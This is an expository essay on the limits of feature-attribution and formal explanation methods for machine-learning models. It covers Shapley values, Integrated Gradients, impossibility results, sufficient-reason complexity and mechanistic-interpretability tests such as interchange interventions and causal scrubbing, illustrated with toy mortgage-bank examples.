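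Under AND, the second feature to switch changes the output from 0 to 1, and under OR the first one does. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/2 at both banks. Integrated Gradients gives the same result if the two formulas also apply to values between 0 and 1. Along the line, the slope in $x_1$ is $\alpha$ for AND and $1 - \alpha$ for OR, and both integrate to 1/2. Any complete and symmetric method must give these scores.

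But if the applicant reduces her payments enough to set $x_1$ to 0, the AND bank grants the loan, while the OR bank still refuses it until she fixes the other problem too. She can't tell from the scores which bank she is dealing with.

### No better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that this problem is general. They consider someone who sees only the scores and wants to infer how the output changes as one feature varies within a small range around its current value, such as whether the output rises or falls as the payments increase.

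Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP in its most common form and Integrated Gradients. It requires only a weak kind of linearity: if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature must get the score it would get if its function were the whole model. The baseline can be a single input or a distribution of inputs. For a distribution, completeness uses the model's average output. The feature has to vary continuously, and part of the baseline has to lie outside the window. For any behaviour inside the window, the class of possible models must also contain the models that behave that way there and continue in straight pieces outside. Reasonably large networks built from $\max(0, \cdot)$, like the mortgage network but bigger, meet this last condition.

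A model that depends only on the payments shows how the proof works. By completeness, its score is $f(0.35) - f(0.2)$ for the applicant and the first baseline. One such model is $f(p) = p - 0.3$, with a score of 0.15. Another equals $0.4 - p$ between 0.33 and 0.37, and from 0.33 down to 0.2 it follows a straight line that ends at $-0.1$. It also has a score of 0.15, because it has the same values at 0.35 and 0.2. Between 0.33 and 0.37, however, higher payments increase the first model's output and reduce the second's. In general, Bilodeau and colleagues take any behaviour inside the window, attach a straight piece outside it, and adjust the slope of that piece to get any score they want, so every score is compatible with every local behaviour.

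Suppose an auditor uses the scores to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with the payments. She can make two kinds of error, calling a falling model rising or a rising model falling. According to the theorem, her worst-case probabilities of these errors add up to at least 1. If she recognises every rising model with probability 90%, there is a falling model that she calls rising with probability at least 90%. She could do as well without the scores, since a coin toss gives 50% for each error, and always answering "rising" gives 100% and 0%.

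Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that drew such a conclusion from scores. In it, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. The theorem doesn't strictly cover criteria that are either on or off, but the same problem arises with a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is on and 0 otherwise. At $(1,1)$, with baseline $(0,0)$, each feature adds 1 if it switches first and subtracts 1 if it switches second, so both have a Shapley value of zero, even though resetting either one to 0 would change the output from 0 to 1.

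### How often the scores mislead in practice

The theorem concerns the worst case, so scores could still be informative about most models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues first test this with a calculation. Let $f(x) = ax^2 - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and explain the output at $x = 1$ against a baseline that is equally often $-0.8$ and $0.8$. The score is $0.36a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. Their signs disagree when $a$ is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens about 31% of the time. The paper also states a more general result, with an error rate of at least a quarter, but the proof assumes that the baseline's average is zero, which is missing from the stated conditions. A baseline fixed at 0.9 satisfies those conditions, yet the signs would disagree less than 1% of the time.

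They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and the origins of wines, and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks and took 20 test examples. To find the true behaviour, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range. Then they checked whether they could tell from the scores if raising the feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Simpler methods based only on the model's behaviour near the input, such as the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

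The first of these tests seems unfair to SHAP. The researchers predicted that the output would rise with a feature if its score was above some threshold. But in a linear model, the score is the feature's weight times its difference from the baseline, so a feature with a positive weight gets a negative score whenever its value is below the baseline. A careful user would divide the score by that difference first. The sign change may also explain why Integrated Gradients did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, since no value can then be below it. The sensitivity test is stronger evidence because it ignores signs. The theorem isn't affected, because it covers every way of reading the scores, including dividing by the difference.

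### Running the model again

Someone who wants to know what happens when a feature changes can change it and run the model again. The applicant could ask each bank for a decision with her payments at 29% of income. Those two queries would show whether the change affects either decision, which she couldn't determine from the scores.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for a related task, finding out whether a feature affects the output at all within a range of length $\delta$. Suppose the output never changes by more than $L$ per unit of the feature. Then $n$ random queries detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

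$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never report an effect that isn't there. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each query has a 40% chance of success, and five queries find the effect with probability 92%. An effect that appears only at the far end of the range takes about twice as many. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, they estimate about 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90%. The user also has to know $L$, and each set of queries answers only the question it was designed for.

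### Simpler models

Another response is to trust the scores only for simpler models. The scores completely determine a linear model's behaviour, provided the input differs from the baseline in every feature. But this doesn't extend far beyond linear models. Both payment models above are additive, so the theorem also applies to additive models with flexible curves, although anyone who can read the curves doesn't need the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that limiting how steep the models can be doesn't help either.

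Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, measure how much curvature matters. They show that if a method satisfies completeness, dummy and linearity, its scores for a smooth model are

$$\phi = \nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - x') + \text{remainder},$$

where the first term multiplies each slope, taken at any chosen point $x_0$, by that feature's distance from the baseline. With features between 0 and 1, the remainder is at most $KdM/2$, where $M$ is the model's greatest curvature and $K$ limits how strongly the scores can respond to a change in the model. So for nearly linear models, all such methods give nearly the same scores, and these reflect the slopes.

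Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider this a weakness of the axioms, because a method that resembles slope times input may share its known faults, such as acting like an edge detector on pictures. They suggest extending the argument to networks built from $\max(0, \cdot)$ by smoothing out the kinks. But as the smooth version approaches the original, its bends sharpen and the bound grows without limit. The gap between the two methods can be large. In the mortgage network with the first baseline, slope times distance at the applicant's position assigns 0.15 to the payments and 0 to the loan, while Integrated Gradients assigns them 0.05 and 0.2.

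### Building scores from boxes

Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose starting again without completeness and dummy. They keep linearity and a requirement that nearly equal models get nearly equal scores. Their simplest models output 1 inside a rectangular box of inputs and 0 outside it. With two features between 0 and 1, the box runs from $a$ to $b$ in the first feature and from $c$ to $d$ in the second. The first feature scores $d - c$ if its value is between $a$ and $b$, and 0 otherwise. The idea is that if the box spans most of the second feature's range, nearly any value of that feature falls within the box's limits, so the first feature deserves most of the credit.

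Any continuous model is approximately a weighted sum of small boxes, so linearity extends the scores to all such models. As the boxes shrink, the first feature's score becomes

$$\phi_1 = \int_0^1 f(x_1, y)\, dy,$$

the average output over all values of the other feature. This is an existing method called partial dependence. Other ways of scoring the boxes produce other weighted averages of the output, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau recover several known methods in this way, though their list includes neither SHAP nor Integrated Gradients. For networks built from $\max(0, \cdot)$ they also give an exact formula, a weighted sum of the network's outputs at one central point in each region where it is linear.

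These scores distinguish the two banks, since at $(1,1)$ each feature scores 1/2 under AND and 1 under OR. But each feature also scores 1 for a bank that refuses everyone, whose output is always 1, even though nothing the applicant changes could help her. The dummy axiom would have prevented this by requiring both scores to be 0.

### Choosing a method by its axioms

The methods can be compared on the same example. Occlusion, which is included in the table, resets one feature to its baseline value and records how much the output drops. The completeness entries for the first four methods follow Sarpong and Commey, who compare more than 20 methods axiom by axiom.

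| Method | AND | OR | Complete? | Meaning of a feature's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | yes | average contribution over random orders |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | yes | slopes added up on the way from the baseline |
| Gradient | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | no | slope at the input |
| Occlusion | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | no | effect of resetting this feature alone |
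| Partial dependence | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 | no | average output with this feature fixed |

An applicant who can fix only one problem should want occlusion, because it shows her that fixing one is enough at the AND bank and useless at the OR bank. But occlusion violates completeness, since its scores add up to 2 at the AND bank and 0 at the OR bank, when the output changed by 1 at each. A bank that has to divide a risk figure among its causes would probably prefer a method that satisfies completeness. Other methods violate other axioms. For example, guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, discards negative slopes inside the network. It can therefore give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, which violates implementation invariance.

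Sarpong and Commey argue that every method also depends on choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline, the path and the meaning of "absent". Suppose a lender's model uses only income, but postcode tracks income perfectly in the data. If absent features take baseline values, postcode gets a Shapley value of zero. If the method instead infers absent features from the present ones, postcode reveals income, so the two share the credit equally. The dummy axiom then holds for $u$ but not for the model, and an auditor might accuse the lender of using postcodes.

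Experts disagree about which version is better. Janzing and colleagues recommend the first for almost all purposes, because the second treats association as causation. Aas and colleagues prefer the second for managing risk, because the first runs the model on combinations of features that never occur. Slack and colleagues showed how to exploit such combinations by training a model that discriminates against real people but shows no bias on the artificial inputs that SHAP uses.

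With so many choices involved, methods can be expected to disagree. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement reveals something about the model only if the methods share their baseline, path and other choices. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices, the axioms the method satisfies and the results of tests on randomised networks.

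They also summarise the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that no method can combine linearity and completeness with a form of faithfulness. The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores, even when the checklist is filled in. Occlusion gives both features zero at the OR bank, although fixing both problems would get the applicant her loan. Either problem alone is enough for a refusal, but this is a fact about sets of features, and a list with one number per feature has no obvious place for it.

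## Input sets that guarantee the output

Another kind of explanation consists of sets of features instead of scores. Take a model $f$, an input $x$ and a set $S$ of features. $S$ is a sufficient reason for the output if holding the features in $S$ at their present values fixes the output, whatever the other features do:

$$f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every possible input } z.$$

The input on the left takes its values from $x$ inside $S$ and from $z$ everywhere else. The set of all features always passes this test, so researchers look for minimal sets, which fail it if any feature is removed. Other papers call these sets "abductive explanations" or "PI explanations", and Darwiche and Ji (2022) treat all these names as synonyms in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*.

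Such sets distinguish the AND bank from the OR bank, even though the two banks' Shapley values were identical. For the applicant with both problems, the AND bank's refusal has one minimal reason, $\{x_1, x_2\}$. The OR bank's refusal has two, $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$, because either problem alone is enough.

### More than one right answer

Suppose a third bank refuses anyone who has both problems or has missed a payment on an earlier loan. If $x_3 = 1$ means a missed payment, the bank's rule is $f = (x_1 \text{ AND } x_2) \text{ OR } x_3$. An applicant at $(1,1,1)$ has all three problems.

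Her refusal has two minimal reasons, $\{x_3\}$ and $\{x_1, x_2\}$. Holding $x_3$ at 1 guarantees a refusal, and so does holding both $x_1$ and $x_2$ at 1. The second set is larger but still minimal, because neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ is enough alone, as the bank would accept someone at $(1,0,0)$ or $(0,1,0)$. Every other sufficient set, such as $\{x_1, x_3\}$, contains one of these two sets and is therefore not minimal.

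The bank could truthfully report either reason. If it mentions only the missed payment, she might wait years for it to drop off her record and then be refused again. A complete list of reasons would prevent this, but it can be very long. If a bank checks for 20 problems and refuses anyone with at least ten, an applicant with all 20 has 184,756 minimal reasons, one for each set of ten problems.

She may find a contrastive reason more useful. This is a set of features that can change the output if their values change. Here the minimal ones are $\{x_1, x_3\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$. A contrastive reason must include at least one feature from every sufficient reason, because any sufficient reason left unchanged would still guarantee the output. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) describes this relationship as a duality, so a full list of either kind determines the other.

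### Guarantees with a probability

"Whatever the other features do" is a strict condition. It covers combinations that no applicant has and, for pictures, every possible pattern of pixels. A single exception disqualifies a set, so the sets that survive can be too large to tell anyone much. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, relax the condition for models with yes-or-no features. They call $S$ a $\delta$-relevant set if

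$$P\bigl(f(y) = f(x) \mid y_S = x_S\bigr) \ge \delta,$$

where $y$ is a random input and every combination of values is equally likely.

For the applicant at $(1,1,1)$, fixing only $x_1$ preserves the refusal with probability 3/4, because the bank then approves only when $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 0. So $\{x_1\}$ is enough at $\delta = 0.75$. With nothing fixed, the bank still refuses 5/8 of all combinations, so at $\delta = 0.6$ the empty set is enough, and the explanation is just that this bank refuses most applicants.

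In the probabilistic version, unlike the strict one, fixing another feature can also make the guarantee worse. Consider an applicant at $(0,1,1)$, whose payments are low. The bank refuses her because of the missed payment. With nothing fixed, the probability of a refusal is again 5/8, but fixing $x_1$ at 0 lowers it to 1/2, since her low payments count in her favour. A program that starts with all the features and drops them one at a time can therefore stop too early, when no single removal is acceptable but removing several features together would be.

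### Rate-distortion explanations

The same group, which includes the mathematician Gitta Kutyniok, extended this idea to models with continuous inputs and outputs. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, keep the features in $S$, fill in the rest at random from a chosen distribution, and measure how far the output moves on average:

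$$D(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(f(x) - f(y)\bigr)^2\right].$$

They then look for the smallest set $S$ whose distortion $D(S)$ stays below a limit. The name comes from data compression, where engineers ask how short a file can be for a given loss of quality. If the output is 0 or 1 and the random filling is uniform, the squared difference is 1 when the decision changes and 0 when it doesn't. So $D(S)$ is half the probability of a change, and $S$ is $\delta$-relevant exactly when $D(S) \le (1-\delta)/2$. For $\{x_1\}$ at the third bank, both sides of this inequality equal 0.125 when $\delta = 0.75$.

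There are too many sets of pixels to try them all, so Macdonald and colleagues give each pixel a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 and blend the original with random noise in that proportion. Gradient descent then minimises $D(s) + \lambda \sum_i s_i$, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for keeping pixels. To estimate $D$ without drawing many samples, they approximate each layer's activations with a normal distribution and calculate how its mean and spread change from layer to layer.

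To test the scores, they started from random images, restored the original pixels in order of score, and measured how quickly the network's output returned to its original value. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, their method recovered the output faster than SHAP and six other methods. On colour photographs, it was best only when few pixels had been restored. This is expected, since the test measures nearly the same quantity that the method minimises. The method also no longer provides the guarantee, because gradient descent may settle on a poor solution and the bell curves are only approximations. Its output is still one number per feature, but the purpose of each number is clearer.

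### What the guarantees cost

How hard it is to find a sufficient reason depends on the type of model. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared decision trees, linear models and neural networks with yes-or-no inputs. In the table, "polynomial" means the computation time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The other entries are complexity classes whose hardest problems probably have no polynomial method. NP and coNP are the least difficult of these, $\Sigma_2^p$ is harder, and #P, a class of counting problems, is harder still.

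| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient set? | NP-complete | polynomial | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| What is the smallest change that alters the output? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the other features give output 1? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

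These sets are easy to find for linear models because each free feature has a worst value that doesn't depend on the others. If a bank refuses when $5x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 \ge 4$, the worst value of every free feature is 0. An applicant at $(1,1,1)$ can keep features in order of weight, largest first, until their weights add up to at least 4, which takes only $x_1$.

To check a set with a tree, one follows every branch that agrees with the fixed values and sees whether they all end in the same decision. Freeing the features one at a time, with a check at each step, then gives a minimal set, but which one depends on the order. For the applicant at $(1,1,1)$, freeing $x_3$ first gives $\{x_1, x_2\}$, and freeing $x_1$ first gives $\{x_3\}$. Finding the smallest set is hard even when the tree is easy to read. An applicant's path through the tree can also include features that the guarantee doesn't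 need. A tree for the third bank that tests $x_1$, then $x_2$, then $x_3$ tests all three for an applicant at $(1,0,1)$, though her value of $x_3$ alone guarantees her refusal.

For a network, checking one set means ruling out every way of filling in the free features that would change the output, and finding the smallest set also requires a search over sets. Barceló and colleagues suggest using this computational difficulty as a measure of interpretability, which would make trees and linear models more interpretable than networks. They don't claim this is the right measure. It doesn't settle whether trees or linear models are more interpretable, since each makes a different question easier to answer, and it doesn't measure whether a person would understand the answer.

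The probabilistic version is harder. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, for $\delta$ of at least 1/2 but below 1, deciding whether a $\delta$-relevant set of a given size exists is complete for $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$, a class that combines a search over sets with a counting problem for each one. Random sampling handles most of the counting if errors are acceptable when the probability is very close to $\delta$, but the search remains hard. Reporting all $d$ features gives a set within a factor of $d$ of the smallest. Unless P = NP, which few mathematicians believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ for any $\alpha > 0$.

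### One applicant or all of them

Bassan, Huang and Katz found in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) that the problem becomes easier if the explanation covers all inputs at once. Their global version averages the probability in the definition of a $\delta$-relevant set over all inputs $x$. This average measures how often two random inputs that agree on $S$ get the same output.

Fixing another feature can't lower this average, because it splits each group of matching inputs into smaller groups whose outputs agree, on average, at least as often. At the third bank, the average rises from about 0.53 with nothing fixed to about 0.56 with $x_1$ fixed, although fixing $x_1$ made the guarantee worse for the applicant at $(0,1,1)$. Dropping features one at a time therefore always ends in a minimal set. If the inputs come from a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that runs in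 polynomial time, including neural networks. Bassan and colleagues show that finding a minimal set for a single input is NP-hard for neural networks even with a fixed dataset.

This result helps an auditor who wants to know which features a bank relies on, but not the refused applicant. It can also mislead the auditor. If no two people in the dataset have exactly the same income, income alone is a perfect global reason for any model, because each person matches only herself. Grouping incomes into brackets would reduce the problem, but the answer would then depend on the brackets.

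### What verifiers can manage

These hardness results all concern the worst case, and a particular trained network may be much easier to analyze. A verifier is a program that either finds an input violating a stated property of a network or proves that none exists. To find a sufficient reason, one can start with the set of all features held fixed, free them one at a time, and use the verifier to check each time whether the output can now change. If it can, the feature goes back into the set. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so this takes 784 checks. If the verifier times out on a pixel, that pixel can stay in the set, which remains sufficient but may no longer be minimal.

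*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* concluded in 2022 that the formal approach doesn't scale to neural networks in practice. In *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024) wrote that its success had been limited to "relatively small networks". *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) computes such explanations for networks whose neurons either fire or stay silent at each time step, but its test case is still MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. A language model's prompt has far more possible values than one of these images.

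### Limits of digital computers

In a September 2026 talk, *From Mathematical Guarantees to Computational Limits of AI Interpretability*, Kutyniok asked which properties an explanation should have and how far anyone can compute or verify them. According to the abstract, the talk would present an approach with rigorous guarantees, including conditions that keep an explanation consistent with the original data. The abstract doesn't name the approach, but a method called ShearletX has a guarantee of this kind. Hiding parts of an image can create new edges, which can form a pattern that triggers the class label by itself. ShearletX avoids this by masking the image in a different mathematical representation. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022) proves that, for idealised continuous images, the result has no edges that the original lacked. The proof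 doesn't show that the visible part is sufficient for the output.

The second half of the abstract is about the difference between the problems that digital and analog computers can solve, however long they run. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2024), in *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints*, studied this difference for inverse problems, such as reconstructing an image from a scanner's measurements. They modeled the digital computer as a Turing machine, which can only approximate most real numbers, and the analog computer as a Blum-Shub-Smale machine, which calculates with real numbers exactly. They found that the analog machine could provide trustworthy solvers under fairly general conditions, and that the digital machine can't guarantee this to the same degree.

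I doubt this result matters much for finding sufficient reasons. With finitely many yes-or-no features, a digital computer can always find the smallest set by trying every combination, so the difficulty is how long the search takes. The result could matter more for explanations that involve continuous quantities. But no one has built a machine that computes with exact real numbers, and Boche and colleagues say the decisive question is whether real analog hardware can deliver the theoretical benefit.

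### Explaining from a sample

Checking a set only against a sample of inputs takes less computation. The set then counts as sufficient if every sampled input that matches it gets the same output. Amgoud and colleagues use a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features each, so one check needs at most 1,616 comparisons, regardless of the model.

They list ten axioms for methods of this kind and prove that five combinations of them are impossible. One consists of these four:

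- Feasibility. An explanation uses only the input's own feature values.
- Success. Every input in the sample gets at least one explanation.
- Irreducibility. An explanation contains nothing unnecessary. Without any one of its values, it would also match an input in the sample from another class.
- Coherence. If two inputs belong to different classes, no possible input matches an explanation of each.

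A sample of three animals is enough to show the conflict. It contains an antelope (milk, no feathers), a crow (feathers, no milk) and a carp (neither), which the model correctly classifies as a mammal, a bird and a fish. The antelope's explanation must be "milk". If it were "no feathers", the carp would match both the antelope's explanation and its own, and "milk and no feathers" is longer than necessary because "milk" already singles out the antelope. By the same reasoning, the crow's explanation must be "feathers". An animal with both milk and feathers would match both explanations, which coherence forbids.

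No such animal exists, but the model would still give an answer for one. It can't answer both "mammal" and "bird", so at least one of the explanations is false of the model. Sufficient reasons that hold for every possible input never conflict like this, but these do because the sample doesn't include the input on which the false explanation fails.

Amgoud and colleagues examine two ways to keep coherence by giving up irreducibility. One is to accept only explanations that conflict with no other valid explanation, but the antelope's explanation then needs 14 of the 16 features. The other is to train a decision tree that agrees with the model on the whole sample, and explain the tree instead. This is fast and coherent, but many trees fit the same sample, and the choice among them is arbitrary. Rudin's objection to imitations also applies, because the tree may disagree with the model on an animal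 outside the sample.

### Same reasons, different steps

Even a perfect sufficient reason describes only the function from inputs to outputs. The third bank could compute its decision as $(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2) \text{ OR } x_3$, or as $(x_1 \text{ OR } x_3) \text{ AND } (x_2 \text{ OR } x_3)$. The two formulas agree on all eight inputs, so they have the same sufficient reasons for every input. But the second never computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$" as a separate step, so someone who took the reason $\{x_1, x_2\}$ as a description of its mechanism would look for an activation that doesn't exist.

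The definition doesn't require the features to be inputs. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* translates a network into a causal model, with a yes-or-no variable for each neuron at each time step and an equation for how that variable depends on the others. The paper restricts its explanations to pixels for simplicity. An explanation could also refer to neurons inside the network, as long as it shares no variables with what it explains.

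## Explanations as causal models of the network's internal steps

The third bank's two formulas reject exactly the same applicants, so researchers can't tell from its decisions which formula its network uses. They have to examine the network's activations or change them. A causal model of the network's internal steps can be wrong even if it predicts every output correctly.

### What makes an explanation mechanistic

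Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations with four properties.

- Model-level. The explanation is about the neural network, not the software around it. A chatbot is a system that runs a network repeatedly, picks a word from its probabilities each time, and may also use tools such as web search. An account based on the chatbot's written reasoning explains the system, not the network.
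- Ontic. Everything the explanation refers to really exists in the model. If someone says that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it, they have described a chain of causes, but there is no aether.
- Causal-mechanistic. The explanation follows a chain of causes step by step, without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it's made of tungsten" refers to something real but leaves out the steps.
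- Falsifiable. It makes predictions that a test could prove wrong, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, put it.

The causal-mechanistic requirement excludes several common kinds of explanation. For the mortgage network, these include a correlation (applicants with high payments are usually refused), a purpose (the network refuses risky applicants to protect the bank) and a general law (networks trained on past decisions tend to repeat them). All three might be true and useful, but none describes how the network gets from the applicant's two figures to a refusal. A mechanistic explanation would follow the two figures through $h_1$ and $h_2$ to the output.

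Some useless explanations also meet the definition. A complete record of every multiplication and addition for one input seems to have all four properties. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and note that every network has one, though it is typically too long to teach anyone much. They use the definition to decide whether an explanation is mechanistic and treat how good the explanation is as a separate question.

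The ontic property is probably the hardest to check, because activations aren't labeled with what they represent. To check it, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Suppose a researcher thinks some activations in the third bank's network represent a missed payment. First, the activations should contain information about missed payments that a simple program could read. Second, the network should use this information, so that removing it makes the decisions worse. Third, the activations should be able to misrepresent the applicant. If the researcher copies them from someone who missed a payment into the calculation for someone who didn't, the network should treat the second person as if she had missed one.

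### Matching outputs and matching steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the model's activations, layer by layer, on the chosen range of inputs. If the third bank's network computes $(x_1 \text{ OR } x_3) \text{ AND } (x_2 \text{ OR } x_3)$, then the explanation $(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2) \text{ OR } x_3$ is behaviourally faithful but explanatorily unfaithful, because the network never computes $x_1 \text{ AND } x_2$.

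Treating an explanation as a causal model of a network's internal steps assumes that the network has a definite set of steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal account of these steps the model's "ur-explanation", and they defend its existence with an argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that scientific theories predict new observations so well that it would be a miracle if they weren't at least roughly true. Likewise, they argue, networks that do well on new data must contain structure that roughly corresponds to the world. They also argue that if a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at every layer, including after interventions, it could fail to roughly match the network's own steps only by a remarkable coincidence.

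The last part of the argument is a good reason to test explanations at every layer. But passing these tests is surprising only if few wrong explanations would also pass, and sometimes many incompatible explanations do.

The definition also leaves out how to compare an explanation's steps with the network's. The steps of an explanation have values such as "yes" or "3", while a layer's activations may be hundreds of decimals. Checking whether they match requires a rule for translating between them.

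### Interchange interventions

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger et al., 2021) uses causal models to explain a network's internal steps. A causal model consists of variables and the equations that link them. The researcher also maps the network's activations to these variables. The causal model is an abstraction of the network if changing the activations always has the same effect on the output as making the matching change to the variables.

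Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a + b + c$, and the hypothesis is that it first computes $S = a + b$ and stores it in an activation $h$. An interchange intervention tests this hypothesis using a base input, $(1,2,3)$, and a source input, $(4,5,6)$.

1. Run the network on the source and record $h$. If the hypothesis is right, $h$ now stands for $4 + 5 = 9$.
2. Run the network on the base. The output is 6.
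3. Run it on the base again, but replace $h$ with the recorded value.
4. Make the same change in the causal model by setting $S = 9$ and leaving $c = 3$. Its output is 12.

If the network's output also changes from 6 to 12, the explanation passes. If the output stays at 6, either the network doesn't use $h$ on this input or $h$ has the same value for both inputs.

One successful swap is weak evidence that $h$ stores $a + b$, especially with these numbers. Suppose $h$ instead stores $b + c$, and the network adds $a$ later. The swap then gives $1 + 5 + 6$, which is also 12. The two hypotheses agree because each source number is 3 more than the corresponding base number, so replacing any two of them adds 6. With the source $(4,5,9)$, a network that stores $a + b$ in $h$ would still output 12, but one that stores $b + c$ would output 15.

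Researchers therefore use many pairs of inputs and report the share that pass. For $n$ pairs of a base $b_k$ and a source $s_k$, the interchange intervention accuracy is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[N(b_k;\, h \leftarrow h(s_k)) = C(b_k;\, S \leftarrow S(s_k))\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the network's output after the swap, $C$ is the causal model's output after the matching swap, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two are equal and 0 otherwise. If all the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9 and $h$ stores $b + c$, the hypothesis $S = a + b$ has an accuracy of 6.7%.

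Wrong hypotheses score much higher when the output is a yes or no. Suppose the third bank's network computes $U = (x_1 \text{ OR } x_3)$ and $V = (x_2 \text{ OR } x_3)$ and refuses if both are 1, but a researcher thinks the activation for $U$ stores $x_1 \text{ AND } x_2$. Of the 64 possible pairs of applicants, 44 (69%) give the predicted decision after the swap. But always answering "refuse" would match the causal model's predictions 62.5% of the time, so the 69% is almost no evidence for the hypothesis. Researchers should report a baseline like this one alongside the accuracy.

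### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research published in 2022, is a related test. It changes everything that is irrelevant according to the hypothesis and checks that the network performs as well as before, whereas an interchange intervention changes a variable and checks that the output changes correctly.

The addition network outputs 6 on the input $(1,2,3)$. According to the hypothesis, the activation $h$ depends only on $a + b$, so replacing its value with the one from another input with the same sum, such as $(0,3,8)$, shouldn't change the output. The activation that stores $c$ can likewise take its value from any input with $c = 3$, such as $(7,7,3)$. If the hypothesis is right, the output is still 6 after both replacements. But if $h$ stores $b + c$ and the other activation stores $a$, the output is $11 + 7 = 18$.

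The usual score compares three averages of the model's loss, a measure of its error:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the original network, and $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after the replacements. Researchers compute $L_{\text{random}}$ by comparing the network's outputs with the correct answers to other, randomly chosen inputs. If the three losses are 0.2, 0.5 and 2.2, the hypothesis recovers $1.7/2.0 = 85\%$ of the loss.

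Because the score is based on averages, a hypothesis can reach 100% if the replacements improve some outputs and worsen others by the same amount. An uninformative hypothesis can also reach 100%. For example, if the hypothesis is that every activation depends on every detail of the input, the only acceptable replacement comes from an identical input, so nothing changes. A high score is therefore impressive only if the hypothesis allowed many replacements.

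### Different steps that pass both tests

Scheurer and colleagues found in 2023 that causal scrubbing can't distinguish some explanations with different internal steps. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) shows that interchange intervention accuracy has the same weakness.

Suppose a network divides $x_1$ by $x_0$ by first computing $1/x_0$ and then multiplying by $x_1$. A proposed explanation is that it stores $x_0$ and divides later. Causal scrubbing replaces the stored value with one from another input that has the same $x_0$. That input also has the same $1/x_0$, so the output doesn't change and the wrong explanation gets a perfect score. An interchange intervention copies the stored value from a source input whose $x_0$ may differ. The copied value is the correct $1/x_0$ for that source, so the output again matches the explanation's prediction.

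According to Palumbo and colleagues, this happens because both methods compare outputs and don't directly check whether the intermediate values match. They propose restricting the translation between activations and variables. A linear translation can't recover $x_0$ from an activation that stores $1/x_0$, because a straight line can't pass through more than two points on the curve $1/x$. With unrestricted translations, the wrong explanation passes again, but the translation itself has to compute $1/x$.

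The mistake is fairly harmless in this example because $x_0$ and $1/x_0$ contain the same information. It would matter more if the translation did most of the computation, since researchers could then attribute steps to the network that only their translation performs.

### Four axioms for mechanistic explanations

Palumbo and colleagues propose axioms for checking the internal values as well as the outputs. They borrow the approach from abstract interpretation, in which programmers analyse software using a simplified version of its data, such as whether a number is positive or negative.

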